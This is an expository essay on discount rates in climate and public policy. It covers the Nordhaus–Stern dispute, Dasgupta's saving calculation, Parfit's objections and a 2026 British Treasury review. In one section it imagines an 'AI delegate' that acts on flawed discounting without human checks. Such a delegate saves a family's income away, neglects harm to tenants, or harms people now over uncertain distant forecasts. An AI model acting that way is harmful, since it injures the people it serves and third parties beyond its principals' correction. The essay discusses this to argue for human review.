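A formula from van der Ploeg (2020), in *Discounting and Climate Policy*, reproduces the pattern without a computer model. On his figures, an extra ton of carbon does about $1.36 of damage a year, and the damage grows in step with the economy. A stream that starts at $1.36, grows at the rate g and continues for ever has a present value of

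social cost of carbon = 1.36 / (r − g)

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage that one more ton of emissions does. If a government sets its carbon tax at this amount, emitters pay for the harm they cause.

| Values | δ | η | r if g = 2% | Price in DICE-2007 | Price from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $35 | $39 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $360 | $1,360 |
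| Stern's δ, higher η | 0.1% | 3 | 6.1% | $36 | $33 |

In the middle row, the formula gives a much higher figure than DICE because it counts damage forever. With a gap of only 0.1 percentage points between r and g, half of the total comes more than 690 years from now. The formula and the model agree closely in the other two rows. The two pairs of values give the same r when growth is 1.4% and similar rates when growth is a little higher or lower, so they lead to nearly the same policy over a century of slowly declining growth.

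The two sets of values would lead to different policies in a world that stopped growing. With growth at zero, r would be 1.5% on Nordhaus's values and 0.1% on the alternative. If consumption fell by 1% a year, the rates would be −0.5% and −2.9%. Observations from a growing economy can't show which set is right, although the difference would matter most if climate change went very badly. An AI delegate that inferred its principal's δ and η from their savings while they were getting richer would have the same problem if they lost their job.

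Anyone who combines a δ near zero with η = 3 is still making a strong moral commitment. In the leaky-bucket test, an η of 3 implies taking money from someone with £50,000 to help someone with £20,000, even if 93% of it is lost. Few people who think climate policy asks too much of the present generation would support redistribution on that scale. Heal points out that η, like δ, is an ethical choice, so nobody can choose a discount rate without making ethical judgments.

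Chris Hope, who built the PAGE climate model that Stern's team used, found a similar sensitivity to discounting. When he replaced the model's usual discounting with the Stern Review's, the social cost of carbon rose from $43 to $364 per ton of carbon. The increase was thus roughly eightfold to tenfold in both models, though they represent the climate and its damage differently.

The current version of DICE supports stronger climate policy than earlier versions did. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) set δ at 1% and η at 1.5 in their preliminary results. The discount rate starts at 4.5% in 2020 and falls to 3.4% by 2100, averaging 3.9%. They also nearly doubled the estimate of damage at a given temperature. Under the model's optimal policy, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $53 per ton of carbon dioxide, several times the 2007 figure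 even after adjusting for inflation. They then repeated the calculation with constant discount rates.

| Constant discount rate | Social cost per ton of carbon dioxide, 2020 | Warming by 2100 under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | 3.0 °C |
| 4% | $51 | 2.9 °C |
| 3% | $87 | 2.6 °C |
| 2% | $170 | 2.2 °C |
| 1% | $429 | 1.9 °C |

In Nordhaus's model, a discount rate of 2% is now enough to bring the best policy close to the Paris Agreement's 2 °C limit.

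Barrage and Nordhaus describe δ as setting the relative importance of generations, but they reduced it from 1.5% to 1% because market interest rates had fallen, not because of any new ethical argument about future people. They add that their approach makes no case for the fairness of existing conditions, and compare themselves to a marine biologist who studies the eating habits of whales without judging them. But DICE goes beyond description, because it also produces a recommended carbon price.

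### Which return?

Market rates of return differ by asset. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, points out that high-grade bonds have returned only about 1% to 2% a year, far less than shares. An economist who relied on bonds could therefore get close to Stern's 1.4% without any ethical argument. Quiggin attributes the popularity of high rates to the tendency of engineers who propose public projects to overestimate the benefits, since heavy discounting offsets some of that optimism. That works tolerably well for roads and dams, but he thinks it gives badly wrong answers on climate change.

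Taxes create a second gap. Suppose a company earns 6% on a new machine and taxes take a third of that, leaving 4% for the shareholder who paid for it. The economy gains the full 6%, which is what society gives up if the machine is never built. The shareholder chose to save for a 4% return, so if either rate reveals their patience, it is the 4%.

Most of the difference between bonds and shares has to do with risk. Shares tend to fall in bad times, when people most need money, so investors want a higher average return before they will hold them. A project should therefore have a higher discount rate if it pays off mainly when people are rich, and a lower one if it works like insurance. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, give the standard adjustment:

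r = r_f + βησ²

Here r_f is the return on a riskless asset, σ² is the variance of consumption growth, and β measures how strongly the project's benefits rise and fall with consumption.

Economists disagree even about the sign of β for emissions cuts. If climate damage is a fixed share of GDP, as van der Ploeg assumes, cuts prevent the most damage in rich futures, so β is positive and the rate should be higher than the return on safe bonds. But climate change might itself make people poor. Cuts would then be worth most in the poorest futures, so β would be negative and the rate should be below the bond rate.

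The size of the adjustment is a bigger problem for Nordhaus's method. With η = 2, β = 1 and van der Ploeg's figure of 3.6% for the yearly volatility of consumption, the adjustment is about a quarter of a percentage point, whereas shares have historically returned several points more than safe bonds. Economists call this mismatch the equity premium puzzle. Nordhaus mentioned it only to set it aside, but it deserves more attention. If investors earn much of the return on capital by bearing risk, fitting δ + ηg to the whole return makes them look more impatient, or more averse to inequality, than they are.

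The return also depends on how long people have to wait, and property is one of the very few assets that pay out a century from now. In Britain and Singapore, buyers can either own a home indefinitely or buy a lease that may last a hundred years or more. The difference in price between a permanent title and a hundred-year lease on an identical home is what buyers will pay today for the right to the home after year 100. If rents never rose, the rent after year 100 would make up 0.3% of the permanent title's value at a discount rate of 6%, and nearly 8% at 2.6%.

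Millner and Heal describe two studies by Stefano Giglio and colleagues that used a large record of such sales. Property returned about 6% a year on average, but the rate for income more than a century away was only 2.6%. This is probably the best market evidence about very long horizons, and it counts against the usual practice of applying the same rate to every date. At 2.6%, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $77 today, compared with $3 at 6%.

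Heal argues that the consumption discount rate equals the return on capital only if markets have no failures such as pollution that nobody pays for, everyone foresees the whole future correctly, and taxes do not create a gap between the return on capital and what savers receive. Climate change is an enormous case of such pollution, so the first condition fails on the subject in dispute.

The philosopher John Broome used this to object to the opportunity-cost argument. Most private investment adds to emissions, and the investor's return leaves out the harm these emissions do to others, so the return to society is lower than the market return. Calculating how much lower requires putting a present value on the harm, which itself requires a discount rate. Kelleher considers this decisive against using private returns as the social discount rate.

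A rough calculation with figures from Barrage and Nordhaus shows how much climate damage can lower the true return on capital. Suppose that $300 of capital yields $100 of output a year and earns a private return of 6%. At the world's average emissions for that much output, the yearly damage is about $1.50 if a ton of carbon dioxide does $53 of harm, and the true return is about 5.5%. If a ton does $429 of harm, the figure in DICE at a discount rate of 1%, the yearly damage is more than $12 and the true return is about 1.8%. The market return needs little correction if one starts with a fairly high discount rate but mostly disappears if one starts with a low rate, so it can't be used to choose between them.

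The $30,000 in Kelleher's example compensates people in 2126 for a ruined crop or a flooded house, but perhaps not for a dead coral reef. Heal argues that some services of nature, such as water and basic food, have no manufactured substitute, and that each kind of good needs its own discount rate. If an environmental good becomes scarcer while everything else becomes more plentiful, its rate can be negative, in which case the return on machines is a poor guide to the value of the reef.

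### What savings reveal about concern for later people

These difficulties concern measuring opportunity cost. Weitzman, however, wanted to learn from people's behaviour how much they care about the future, so that economists wouldn't have to decide for them. Even an accurately measured return may be poor evidence of how much people care.

In the 1960s, Sen described the isolation paradox, a case in which people's private savings don't reflect their own views. Imagine a hundred citizens who each value a dollar for any stranger, now or in the next century, as much as ten cents for themselves. A dollar saved today will give some stranger $2 a century from now. No citizen will save it alone, because they would give up a dollar for a benefit they value at 20 cents. Now suppose they vote on a law that makes everyone save a dollar. Each citizen would lose a dollar and would also count the losses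 of the other ninety-nine at $9.90, for a total of $10.90. But the law would give later strangers $200, which each citizen values at $20, so all hundred vote for it.

From their savings alone, an economist would conclude that these citizens want a tenfold return, or about 2.3% a year, before they will help people in the next century. As voters, the same citizens would accept a return of 9% over the century, or less than 0.1% a year. Nobody has imposed a foreign morality on them, so the charge of "Government House" utilitarianism fails here. Their votes reflect their concern for strangers better than their savings do, because the law matches each person's sacrifice with ninety-nine others.

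The paradox is weaker when savings go to the savers' own children, and it disappears if people favour their children over other children by the same ratio as they favour themselves over their neighbours. A family's investments may therefore be decent evidence of how much it wants to leave to its heirs, which is useful to an AI delegate managing the family's building. They are much worse evidence about climate policy, because hardly any of the people who benefit from a ton of avoided emissions are the payer's grandchildren.

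People who aren't yet born have no savings, so their preferences affect market prices only through the concern of people alive now. Millner and Heal show what this leaves out, using a model in which everyone cares about their children and knows that the children will care about theirs. If each generation gives its children's well-being half the weight of its own enjoyment, market prices reflect weights of 1, ½ and ¼ on the enjoyment of the living, their children and their grandchildren. A planner who also gives the children's well-being a direct weight of one half, on top of the parents' concern for it, uses weights of 1, 1 and ½. Any direct concern for later generations makes the planner more patient than the market.

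A planner who left out the parents' love and gave everyone's own enjoyment equal weight would use weights of 1, 1 and 1, and would be even more patient. So the objection that this planner counts children twice, once for their own sake and again because their parents love them, does not support the market's weights. Those weights are right only if later people matter solely because living people care about them.

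Market choices also fail to reveal some of a person's preferences about their own life. Millner and Heal describe an argument by the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy that people can have preferences about the past but can't act on them. At seventy, a woman may wish she had spent less at forty, but nothing she buys or sells reveals this wish, because the money is gone. Her choices at each age show only how she weighs the present against the future. Caplin and Leahy found plausible conditions under which the market outcome is the most impatient of all those that efficiently balance the preferences of a person's earlier and later selves. So an AI delegate that learned its principal's patience from bank records alone would tend to reflect the preferences of the principal's earlier selves and miss those of the later ones.

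Defenders of market rates often say that these rates are at least democratic. Baum replies in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates* that analysts must make an ethical decision about who belongs to society before they can report society's view. Using market returns excludes everyone not yet born and weights living people by their wealth, because larger savings have more effect on interest rates.

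Even a perfect measurement of what living people want would not settle whether they are entitled to it. Suppose the residents of a town dump waste in a river, and their spending shows that they care little about the village downstream. Their spending is good evidence of their preferences, but it doesn't show that the villagers' health matters less, and nobody would use it to set the limit on dumping. Kelleher thinks the best reply for someone like Weitzman is to drop the moral claim and say that the analysis only works out what the present generation's preferences imply. Reporting that is honest and useful, as long as nobody presents it as the answer to what the present generation owes.

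### Two rates for two questions

The economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams argued in 2012 that economists use "discount rate" to mean two different things, a distinction that makes much of the dispute easier to follow. The finance-equivalent rate is the return on capital, and it measures opportunity cost. Analysts need it to determine whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose. The social-welfare-equivalent rate comes from the Ramsey rule, and it measures what later consumption adds to well-being. The two rates would be equal in a perfect market but can differ widely in real ones, so there is no reason to expect one number to serve both purposes.

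Kelleher's $100 project yields $1,000 of benefits in 2126. At a welfare rate of 1.4%, those benefits are worth about $250 today, so the project does more good than spending the $100 on consumption now. At a finance rate of 6%, they are worth $3, so people in 2126 couldn't repay the project's cost with interest, and putting the $100 in a fund would be better. Both results are correct because they compare the project with different alternatives.

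Goulder and Williams suggested that Nordhaus is really interested in compensation, and the fiscal experiment fits that reading well. Kelleher reports a finding by David von Below and colleagues that also fits. If DICE's welfare function at market rates is a ranking of all possible outcomes, the path it ranks highest makes early generations richer than they would be under present policies, and later ones poorer into the twenty-third century. Nordhaus has never campaigned for that path, so he more likely uses the function to find an efficient carbon price and doesn't mean it as a complete account of what one generation owes another.

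But the compensation test has well-known faults, and Kelleher thinks it should have been abandoned years ago because of them. It checks only whether the winners could compensate the losers, and a world in which they could but don't may be no better than before. The usual method, adding up what people would pay, doesn't reliably show that compensation is possible. A change and its reversal can even both pass the test. So a project that passes at the finance rate still needs a separate argument that it makes things better.

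The sound way to combine the two ideas is to trace every effect back to consumption. An analyst uses the return on capital to forecast what people would have consumed, and when, if they had not paid for the project, and subtracts any harm the alternative investment would do to others. The analyst then uses the welfare rate to compare consumption at different dates. Nordhaus is right that nobody can judge an emissions cut without knowing what else the money would do. A δ of zero does not justify choosing an investment that returns 2% over a safe one that returns 6% to the same people. But knowing the alternative doesn't tell anyone how to weigh a loss in 2026 against a gain in 2126 when they go to different people, and Stern is right about that.

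The drains illustrate the method. Suppose the family values later money at 1.4% a year, which makes the avoided damage worth $28,700 today, and its investments earn 6%. If the family would otherwise spend the $10,000 on holidays, the drains are worth buying because they cost only that $10,000. If it would leave the money invested for forty years, buying the drains means giving up $103,000 at the end of that period. That is worth about $59,000 today, more than the damage avoided, so the family should not buy them. The family breaks even if it would invest about 38% of the money and spend the rest. The AI delegate should therefore find out what the family would otherwise do with the $10,000 before looking up an interest rate.

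## What very low and very high rates lead to

Ethical argument is compatible with more than one value of δ, and market returns don't determine it. Another way to choose δ is to look at the decisions that different values lead to. Koopmans recommended this in the 1960s because he thought the question of how much a society should save was too unfamiliar for anyone to fix δ before seeing what the alternatives implied. Both camps in the climate dispute have used this test, mostly on the values the other camp prefers.

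An absurd result shows that some part of the calculation is wrong, but not which part. The fault may also lie in η, the growth forecast or the assumption about what investments are available.

### Saving 97.5% of income

Days after the Stern Review came out, Dasgupta (2006) calculated in *Accounting for well-being* that Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1 would require people in a simple economy to save 97.5% of their output, while Britain was saving about 15%.

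In an economy of this kind, all output comes from wealth, which includes skills and knowledge as well as machines. Wealth earns 4% a year, without risk and without limit, and people grow richer only by saving. If they save a share s of their output, wealth and consumption both grow at 4s percent a year. They should save more as long as the return on saving is above the consumption discount rate. But extra saving makes later people richer, which raises the discount rate, and the two meet when

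4 = δ + η · 4s

so that

s = (4 − δ) / 4η

Stern's values give 3.9/4, or 97.5%, so Dasgupta's figure is right for this economy.

Suppose an AI delegate manages a $1 million fund that earns 4% a year for a family with no other income. On Stern's values, the delegate should pay out $1,000 in the first year and reinvest the other $39,000 of earnings. The payments would grow by 3.9% a year and take about 95 years to reach $40,000, which the family could have had every year by reinvesting nothing. After 200 years, the payments would be about $2.4 million a year.

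When η is 1, the best payout is δ times the fund, whatever the fund earns. If δ is exactly zero, the delegate would never pay out anything, because it could improve any plan that included a payment by delaying part of it. Critics of utilitarianism often complain that it requires rich people to give most of their money to poor ones. Greaves points out that the demand to save for later is harder to accept, because the people who benefit are already richer than the people who make the sacrifice.

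Dasgupta called the 97.5% savings rate "patently absurd" and blamed the choice of η. He had little quarrel with a δ of 0.1%. The formula shows how much each parameter affects the savings rate.

| δ | η | Share of output saved | First payout from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% | $20,500 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 32.5% | $27,000 |
| 2% | 1 | 50% | $20,000 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 31% | $27,500 |

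Raising η from 1 to 2 reduces saving about as much as raising δ from 0.1% to 2%, without giving anyone's well-being less weight because it comes later. Some of the resulting saving rates are still high. Greaves reports a calculation by Arrow in which people must save more than two-thirds of their income if δ is zero, and the formula above gives exactly two-thirds when η is 1.5. Dasgupta came to favour values of η between 2 and 4.

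The problem may also lie in the assumptions about the economy. Quiggin (2006), in *Stern and the critics on discounting*, objects that if the world had an unlimited supply of safe projects returning 4%, safe bonds would return 4% too, but they return 1% to 2%. He adds that most growth comes from technical progress, which makes later people richer whether or not anyone saves. Greaves reports that Simon Dietz, Hepburn and Stern gave a similar answer.

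A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that growth comes from new knowledge and that each extra machine adds less than the last. On a path of steady growth, people have to invest enough for capital to grow at the rate g and to replace the fraction d that wears out each year. If the owners of capital receive a share α of output, then

saving / output = α(g + d) / (r + d)

With Stern's g of 1.3% and r of 1.4%, and common textbook values of one-third for α and 5% for d, the share of output to be saved is 33%, or 27% if η is 2. The economist Kathryn Smith, who tested Stern's values in standard growth theory and in Nordhaus's DICE model, got 26% with the higher η that Stern later adopted. The share can never exceed α because r is above g. On this more realistic account, Stern's original values imply a saving rate about twice Britain's at the time, which is demanding but not absurd.

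Stern also objected that Dasgupta's economy was artificial. Dasgupta agreed, but said that nobody can see which parameter is responsible for a result in a large computer model. His example is a good way to test what η = 1 means, though it doesn't reliably show how much a country should save.

### A small loss that lasts forever

In 2007 Nordhaus imagined that scientists had found a "wrinkle" in the climate that would permanently reduce world consumption by 0.1%, starting in 2200. On Stern's values, the world should give up as much as 56% of one year's consumption to remove it. Average consumption would fall from $10,000 to $4,400 for that year so that people two centuries later could have $130,000 instead of $129,870, according to Nordhaus's figures as quoted in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy* (Rendall 2019).

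The derivation is short. When η is 1, well-being is the logarithm of consumption, so a 0.1% loss costs 0.001 units of well-being however rich people are. Adding up that loss from year 200 onwards, with δ at 0.1%, gives

0.001 · e^(−0.001 × 200) / 0.001 ≈ 0.82

Giving up a share x of consumption today lowers utility by −ln(1 − x) units. This loss equals 0.82 units when x = 1 − e^(−0.82), or about 56%.

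Half of the 0.82 comes from losses after about the year 2890, so modest changes to the assumptions about people living nine hundred or more years from now greatly change the result.

| Assumption | Share of one year's consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| Stern's values | 56% |
| Extinction risk of 0.01% a year, not 0.1% | more than 99.9% |
| Extinction risk of 0.7% a year | 3.5% |
| Stern's values, plus a 1% chance each year that something makes the wrinkle harmless | 1% |
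| Stern's values, but with η = 2 | 0.4% |

None of these changes involves impatience. The fourth row matters most in practice, because nobody knows what people in 2200 will be able to repair. Quiggin thinks this ignorance is the most reasonable ground for objecting to low rates. Later generations may or may not be able to restore a ruined ecosystem cheaply, and he sees no good way to put a probability on it. Mintz-Woo would widen Stern's extinction allowance to cover such outside events, and says in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* that this makes the demands on the present less extreme.

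The second row should worry anyone who finds this reassuring. Someone who succeeds in making humanity safer would then owe nearly a whole year's consumption to prevent a trivial loss. Some people will want a firmer limit on sacrifice than a favourable forecast can give, but a higher discount rate doesn't provide one either. At 4% a year, $130 for one person in 2200 is worth about five cents today. But Rendall imagines that people have by then shrunk to five inches tall, so that the earth can hold many more of them. If there were 108,000 times as many people as now, the great sacrifice would again be worthwhile, even if the loss lasted only one year. A larger η would change the threshold, but there would still be one.

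Rendall's example shows that the puzzle is more about adding up small benefits than about time. The example has the same structure as a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a man lies in agony in a television station and rescuing him would interrupt the World Cup for hundreds of millions of viewers. If enough small benefits can outweigh any large burden, then some number of viewers would be enough to justify leaving him there.

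Rendall's own solution is a limit on what morality can require. People may refuse to make a severe sacrifice for others who would be much better off anyway, no matter how many would benefit. Such limits don't easily explain why few people object when health services treat millions of headaches with money that might have cured one rare disease. But a limit addresses the problem better than a discount rate does, because it still holds as the number of beneficiaries grows.

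Rendall's limit blocks the wrinkle but leaves the case for preventing a catastrophe intact, because future people may be richer on average and still be poor in the worst scenarios. If there is a 1% chance that climate change impoverishes most of them, the present generation can't excuse inaction by pointing to the other 99%. This is close to Stern's position. He based his advice mainly on the risk of warming of 5 °C or more, and treated the formal calculations as a supplement.

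### Remote possibilities and preventive wars

If the wrinkle has only a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss falls from 0.82 units to 0.082, and removing the danger is still worth about 8% of a year's consumption. Nordhaus worried that decision-makers with very low rates would overreact to such remote possibilities. He imagined governments starting wars over nuclear proliferation a century ahead, a shift in the balance of power two centuries ahead, or speculative technologies three centuries ahead. He doubted that the world would survive such strategists for long.

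Suppose a government could start a war that would kill one million people, and believes that this would reduce the chance of a far worse war in 2126 by one percentage point. If the later war would kill 200 million, starting the first one prevents two million expected deaths. Those deaths count as 1.8 million at a δ of 0.1% and about 450,000 at 1.5%, so the government starts the war only at the lower rate.

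The higher rate gives the better decision for a bad reason, since it would also cut more than three-quarters of the value of a treaty that prevented the later war without killing anyone. The government's plan is flawed because it involves killing a million people and relies on a forecast nobody could make. If the government admitted a 40% chance that attacking would raise the later risk by a percentage point instead of lowering it, the expected benefit would fall from two million lives to 400,000, and the plan would fail even with δ at zero.

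Nordhaus's warning about very low rates is still a good one, because governments don't always admit how uncertain their forecasts are. A high δ protects people against overconfident planners, but it also neglects distant harms that planners have good reason to expect.

### Hospitals that can always wait

Freeman and Groom give the example of a hospital that, if δ is zero, could just as well open in a thousand years as now. They say such examples help people see what each position commits them to, but don't settle the value of δ.

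The problem in this example gets worse if money can grow. A hospital fund that earned 1% a year could build four hospitals in 140 years, so a planner with a δ of zero would wait. In 2166 the same reasoning would favour waiting again. The 0.5% that Freeman and Groom recommend doesn't prevent this, because the four later hospitals would still count as about two, more than the one available now. A planner would need either a δ above the fund's return or some other reason to stop waiting. Two good reasons are that a town's fourth hospital does less good than its first and that a fund may not survive for 140 years. The first works like η, and the second is a hazard rate.

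In a related argument from 1981, Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey showed that the claims of an endlessly growing future can outweigh those of the present when δ is zero. Freeman and Groom, who describe the argument, stress that the result depends on the assumed investments and time horizon, and does not prove that every rational government must be impatient. The hospital fund supports their reading.

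### Deaths centuries away

High discount rates give bad results when the harm is death. In *The Further Future*, Parfit considered radiation that might escape from nuclear waste. At a rate of 5%, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is about 300 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number.

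| Yearly rate applied to deaths | Deaths in 100 years that equal one today | In 200 years | In 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 20 | 390 |
| 3% | 19 | 370 | 136,000 |
| 5% | 130 | 17,000 | 300 million |

At a discount rate of 5%, a disaster that killed eight billion people 470 years from now would count for less than a single death today. At 3%, the same is true after about 775 years.

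In 1992, Cowen and Parfit imagined someone who has just turned 21 and learns that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If Cleopatra's advisers had discounted well-being at even 1% a year, one life in her time would have outweighed more than 700 million lives today, so they could easily have judged the dessert to be worth the later death.

Parfit rejects the most tempting defence of a high rate, which is that someone may find a treatment for radiation sickness in the next four centuries. He replies that the chance of a cure lowers the expected number of deaths but doesn't make any death that does occur less bad, which parallels the point about Stern's extinction allowance.

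A high discount rate doesn't always treat distant deaths as almost worthless. Of Nordhaus's r of 5.5%, 4 points come from growing wealth (ηg) and only 1.5 from pure time preference (δ). The dollar value of preventing a death should also rise by 4% a year as people get richer, so discounting it at 5.5% leaves a net rate of 1.5%, which is δ. An analyst who uses 5.5% but mistakenly holds the dollar value of a life fixed does treat distant deaths as almost worthless.

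The objection therefore applies to δ, and some economists have used a high value for it. Dasgupta notes that Nordhaus for a time set δ at 3% in his models and lowered it to about 1% over three centuries. If the decline was steady, one death today counted about as much as 400 deaths 300 years later.

A high δ also has odd implications for how one person should spend over a lifetime. Quiggin considers someone whose savings earn nothing after inflation. If δ = 2% and η = 1, the Ramsey rule implies that their spending should fall by 2% a year. Someone who starts at 30 would spend about half as much at 65 and about 30% as much at 90. Few people would choose this plan for themselves or want an AI delegate to choose it for them.

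Very low and very high values of δ both fail Koopmans's test, but the bad results of a low δ mostly go away when the analyst corrects something else, such as η, the source of growth or the chance that a plan fails. Changing η does not fix how a high δ treats distant deaths, because the loss is a life and not a sum of money. This favours a low δ for harms to other people, provided that the rest of the calculation is realistic.

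### An AI delegate that acts on the result

When Dasgupta arrived at a saving rate of 97.5%, he saw that it was absurd and looked for the fault. The number did no harm because nobody's income depended on it. The same calculation becomes dangerous when an AI delegate controls the money and nobody checks the result before it takes effect, because the delegate would save that share and send the family the remaining $1,000.

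The family would at least notice quickly and complain. The effects of too high a rate are much harder to catch. A delegate that applied 5% to everything, including harm to other people, might neglect the drains for forty years and please its principals the whole time. The tenants living on the ground floor when it flooded would have the most reason to complain. If developers relied on complaints to correct their delegates, they would gradually make the delegates more impatient, even where patience had been right.

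A delegate can also consider far more plans than an economist can, which makes errors about the distant future more harmful. Suppose it compares a thousand plans that will all be worth nothing in a century, and the errors in its forecasts of their value have a standard deviation of $1 million. The best of them will appear to be worth more than $3 million by luck alone. A discount rate of 5% shrinks that error to less than 1% of its size, but a rate of 0.1% leaves nine-tenths of it. A patient delegate that trusted its own forecasts would therefore tend to choose the plans it was most wrong about. The right correction is to trust distant forecasts less, because raising δ would also shrink the harms that the delegate had good evidence for.

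Some of these mistakes are easy to correct. If a fund has paid out too little for two years, it still has the money, and the delegate can pay it out in the third. But if a delegate harms someone now to prevent a remote danger and the forecast is wrong, it can't undo the harm. Nordhaus's strategists are the extreme case, and a person should check any such plan before the delegate acts, whatever δ it uses.

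## How experts and governments choose a rate

Officials who have to judge whether a hospital or a reservoir is worth its cost must choose a discount rate even while philosophers and economists disagree about δ. British and American officials have based the rate on a mixture of expert opinion, bond yields and judgement. They have changed it several times, not always because of new evidence.

### Surveys of experts

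Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, wrote to the roughly 600 economists who had recently published on social discounting, and more than 200 replied. Respondents gave a separate figure for each part of the Ramsey rule and recommended an overall risk-free rate for long-lived public projects. About 180 gave a value for δ. The mean was 1.1%, the median was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero.

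The mean is more than double the median because a few economists gave very high figures. A government that wants to follow the experts on δ still has to choose among the mean, the median and the most common answer, and the choice matters a great deal. The well-being of someone alive a century from now counts for a third as much as ours at the mean, about 61% as much at the median, and just as much at the most common answer.

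The same economists agreed much more about r. Their median recommendation was 2%, and more than three-quarters of them found that rate acceptable. Yet when Drupp and colleagues applied the Ramsey rule to each person's own figures for δ, η and g, the median was 3%. Most respondents must have been allowing for something the simple rule omits, such as uncertainty about growth. The consensus on r therefore doesn't imply a consensus on δ.

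Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2023) put similar questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*. The philosophers' median δ was zero, as their arguments about impartiality would suggest, yet their median overall rate was also 2%. This is somewhat reassuring for a finance ministry that needs only r, but it would not be if growth stopped, because r would then depend almost entirely on δ, on which the two professions differ.

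Freeman and Groom ran the most recent survey as part of their review for the British Treasury. They opened it to anyone in January 2026 and asked for replies by the end of February. They advertised it on their own social media, through three professional associations and in 70 emails to university departments, and also sent it to the specialists they had invited to their expert panels. Each group received a different link to the same questions so that the answers could be compared. The median δ was 0.5% among all respondents and 0.1%, Stern's figure, in the expert subgroup.

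The sample shows little about what British taxpayers want, because people chose whether to take part and most of the advertising reached academics. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. They also helped to run all three surveys, so the surveys aren't independent checks on one another.

### The old British formula

The Treasury's Green Book is the manual that British departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. For more than twenty years its standard discount rate was 3.5% after inflation. The formula was the Ramsey rule with an extra term, L:

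r = δ + ηg + L = 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 3.5%

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gave a plausible range for δ of 0% to 1% and used the midpoint. Its growth figure was the average growth in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. L was supposed to cover catastrophic risk, but it combined the chances of human extinction, an individual's death and a project becoming obsolete, and nobody had specified how much of the 1% belonged to each.

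By 2025, according to HM Treasury, some users of the manual were complaining that the rate was unfair to large schemes whose benefits arrive late. The Treasury appointed Freeman and Groom that December. It gave them full authority over what they published but kept the right to reject their advice. They reported on 30 June 2026.

### The 2026 review, step by step

Freeman and Groom first had to choose between a rate based on welfare and one based on market returns, and they kept the welfare approach because the whole manual is about social value. But they warned against taking the Ramsey rule literally and treated its result as a central estimate to compare with other evidence.

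They left δ at 0.5%, though they didn't think the data determined it. Their table of plausible values for δ lists "0 or 0.5%", and they chose the higher value based on the available evidence and expert opinion.

The growth rate, g, was easier to choose. They reduced it from 2% to 1.5%, roughly in line with official long-term forecasts and the past fifty years of British data.

Freeman and Groom recommend an η of 1.25 both for discounting, where it was 1, and for giving extra weight to benefits for poorer people alive today, where the Green Book used 1.3. Recent British evidence puts η between 1 and 1.5. At 1.25, a pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income, whether the two people live in different towns or in different centuries. Using the same value for both is an improvement, because it's hard to see why a government should be more averse to inequality in one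 case than in the other.

They also subtracted 0.5 points for the possibility of a rare economic disaster, such as a very deep depression, whereas Stern added 0.1 points for the possibility of extinction. The adjustments have opposite signs because extinction would leave nobody to benefit from today's investments, while a depression would leave people who badly needed them.

These choices change the rate as follows.

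| Step | Rate after the step |
|---|---|
| Old values, without L | 2.5% |
| Lower g from 2% to 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Raise η from 1 to 1.25 | 2.375% |
| Subtract 0.5 points for rare disasters | 1.875% |
| Round up after comparison with other evidence | 2.0% |
| Add 1 point for ordinary project risk | 3.0% |

The headline rate falls by half a point, and none of the fall comes from δ. The new formula gives the well-being of people in 2126 the same weight as the old one did. The main change is in the forecast of how rich they will be, so a minister would be mistaken to present the new rate as a sign of greater concern for future generations.

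The rounding in the fifth row came after a comparison with bond yields. In June 2026, inflation-linked British government bonds yielded 1.7% a year over ten years, 2.2% over twenty or thirty, and 2.0% over forty. The survey and much of the guidance from other countries also supported a rate of about 2%.

The match between the formula and the bond market is less impressive than it looks. Freeman and Groom give a plausible range for every term, and combining the extremes produces rates from 0% to about 3.1%, a range that would include almost any normal bond yield. The match also depended on timing, because British real yields had been negative only a few years earlier. Freeman and Groom attribute that earlier gap to special factors such as the Bank of England's bond purchases, and recommend an early review if yields turn negative again for a sustained period. In practice, the market therefore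 has considerable influence over a rate officially based on welfare.

The last step keeps the old 1% but gives it a new justification. L becomes a premium for the risk that a project's benefits will be largest when people are already well off. The evidence doesn't settle its size. Estimates are about 0.5% from the welfare model, 1.9% from financial markets, close to 1% from the survey, and between 0% and 2% from other governments. Freeman and Groom settled on 1% and moved the chance of obsolescence into the forecast of a project's benefits.

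They make an exception for what they call social insurance, which covers projects such as pandemic preparation whose benefits come mainly in a disaster. The premium for these projects is −0.5%, which gives a rate of 1.5%. A benefit of £1,000 in thirty years is worth £640 today if the Treasury classifies the project as social insurance and £412 if it doesn't. The two rates differ by 1.5 points, three times the difference between a δ of zero and a δ of 0.5%, so for some projects the classification will matter much more than the choice of δ.

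For standard projects, the rate falls to 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125, mostly because long-run economic growth is uncertain. Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials calculate the effects on welfare directly instead of using a standard rate, because small errors in a discount rate compound over such long periods.

They want the same for projects large enough to change the economy's growth. The Ramsey rule takes growth, g, as given, which makes no sense if the project alters it. The IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, similarly questioned in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* whether methods designed for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to bring about fundamental change.

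### One rate, and no test at δ = 0

Under the old guidance, officials appraising a very long-term project did the calculation twice, once with δ at 0.5% and once with δ at zero. Freeman and Groom recommend ending this test. The recommendation needs a good defence because they themselves list zero as a plausible value.

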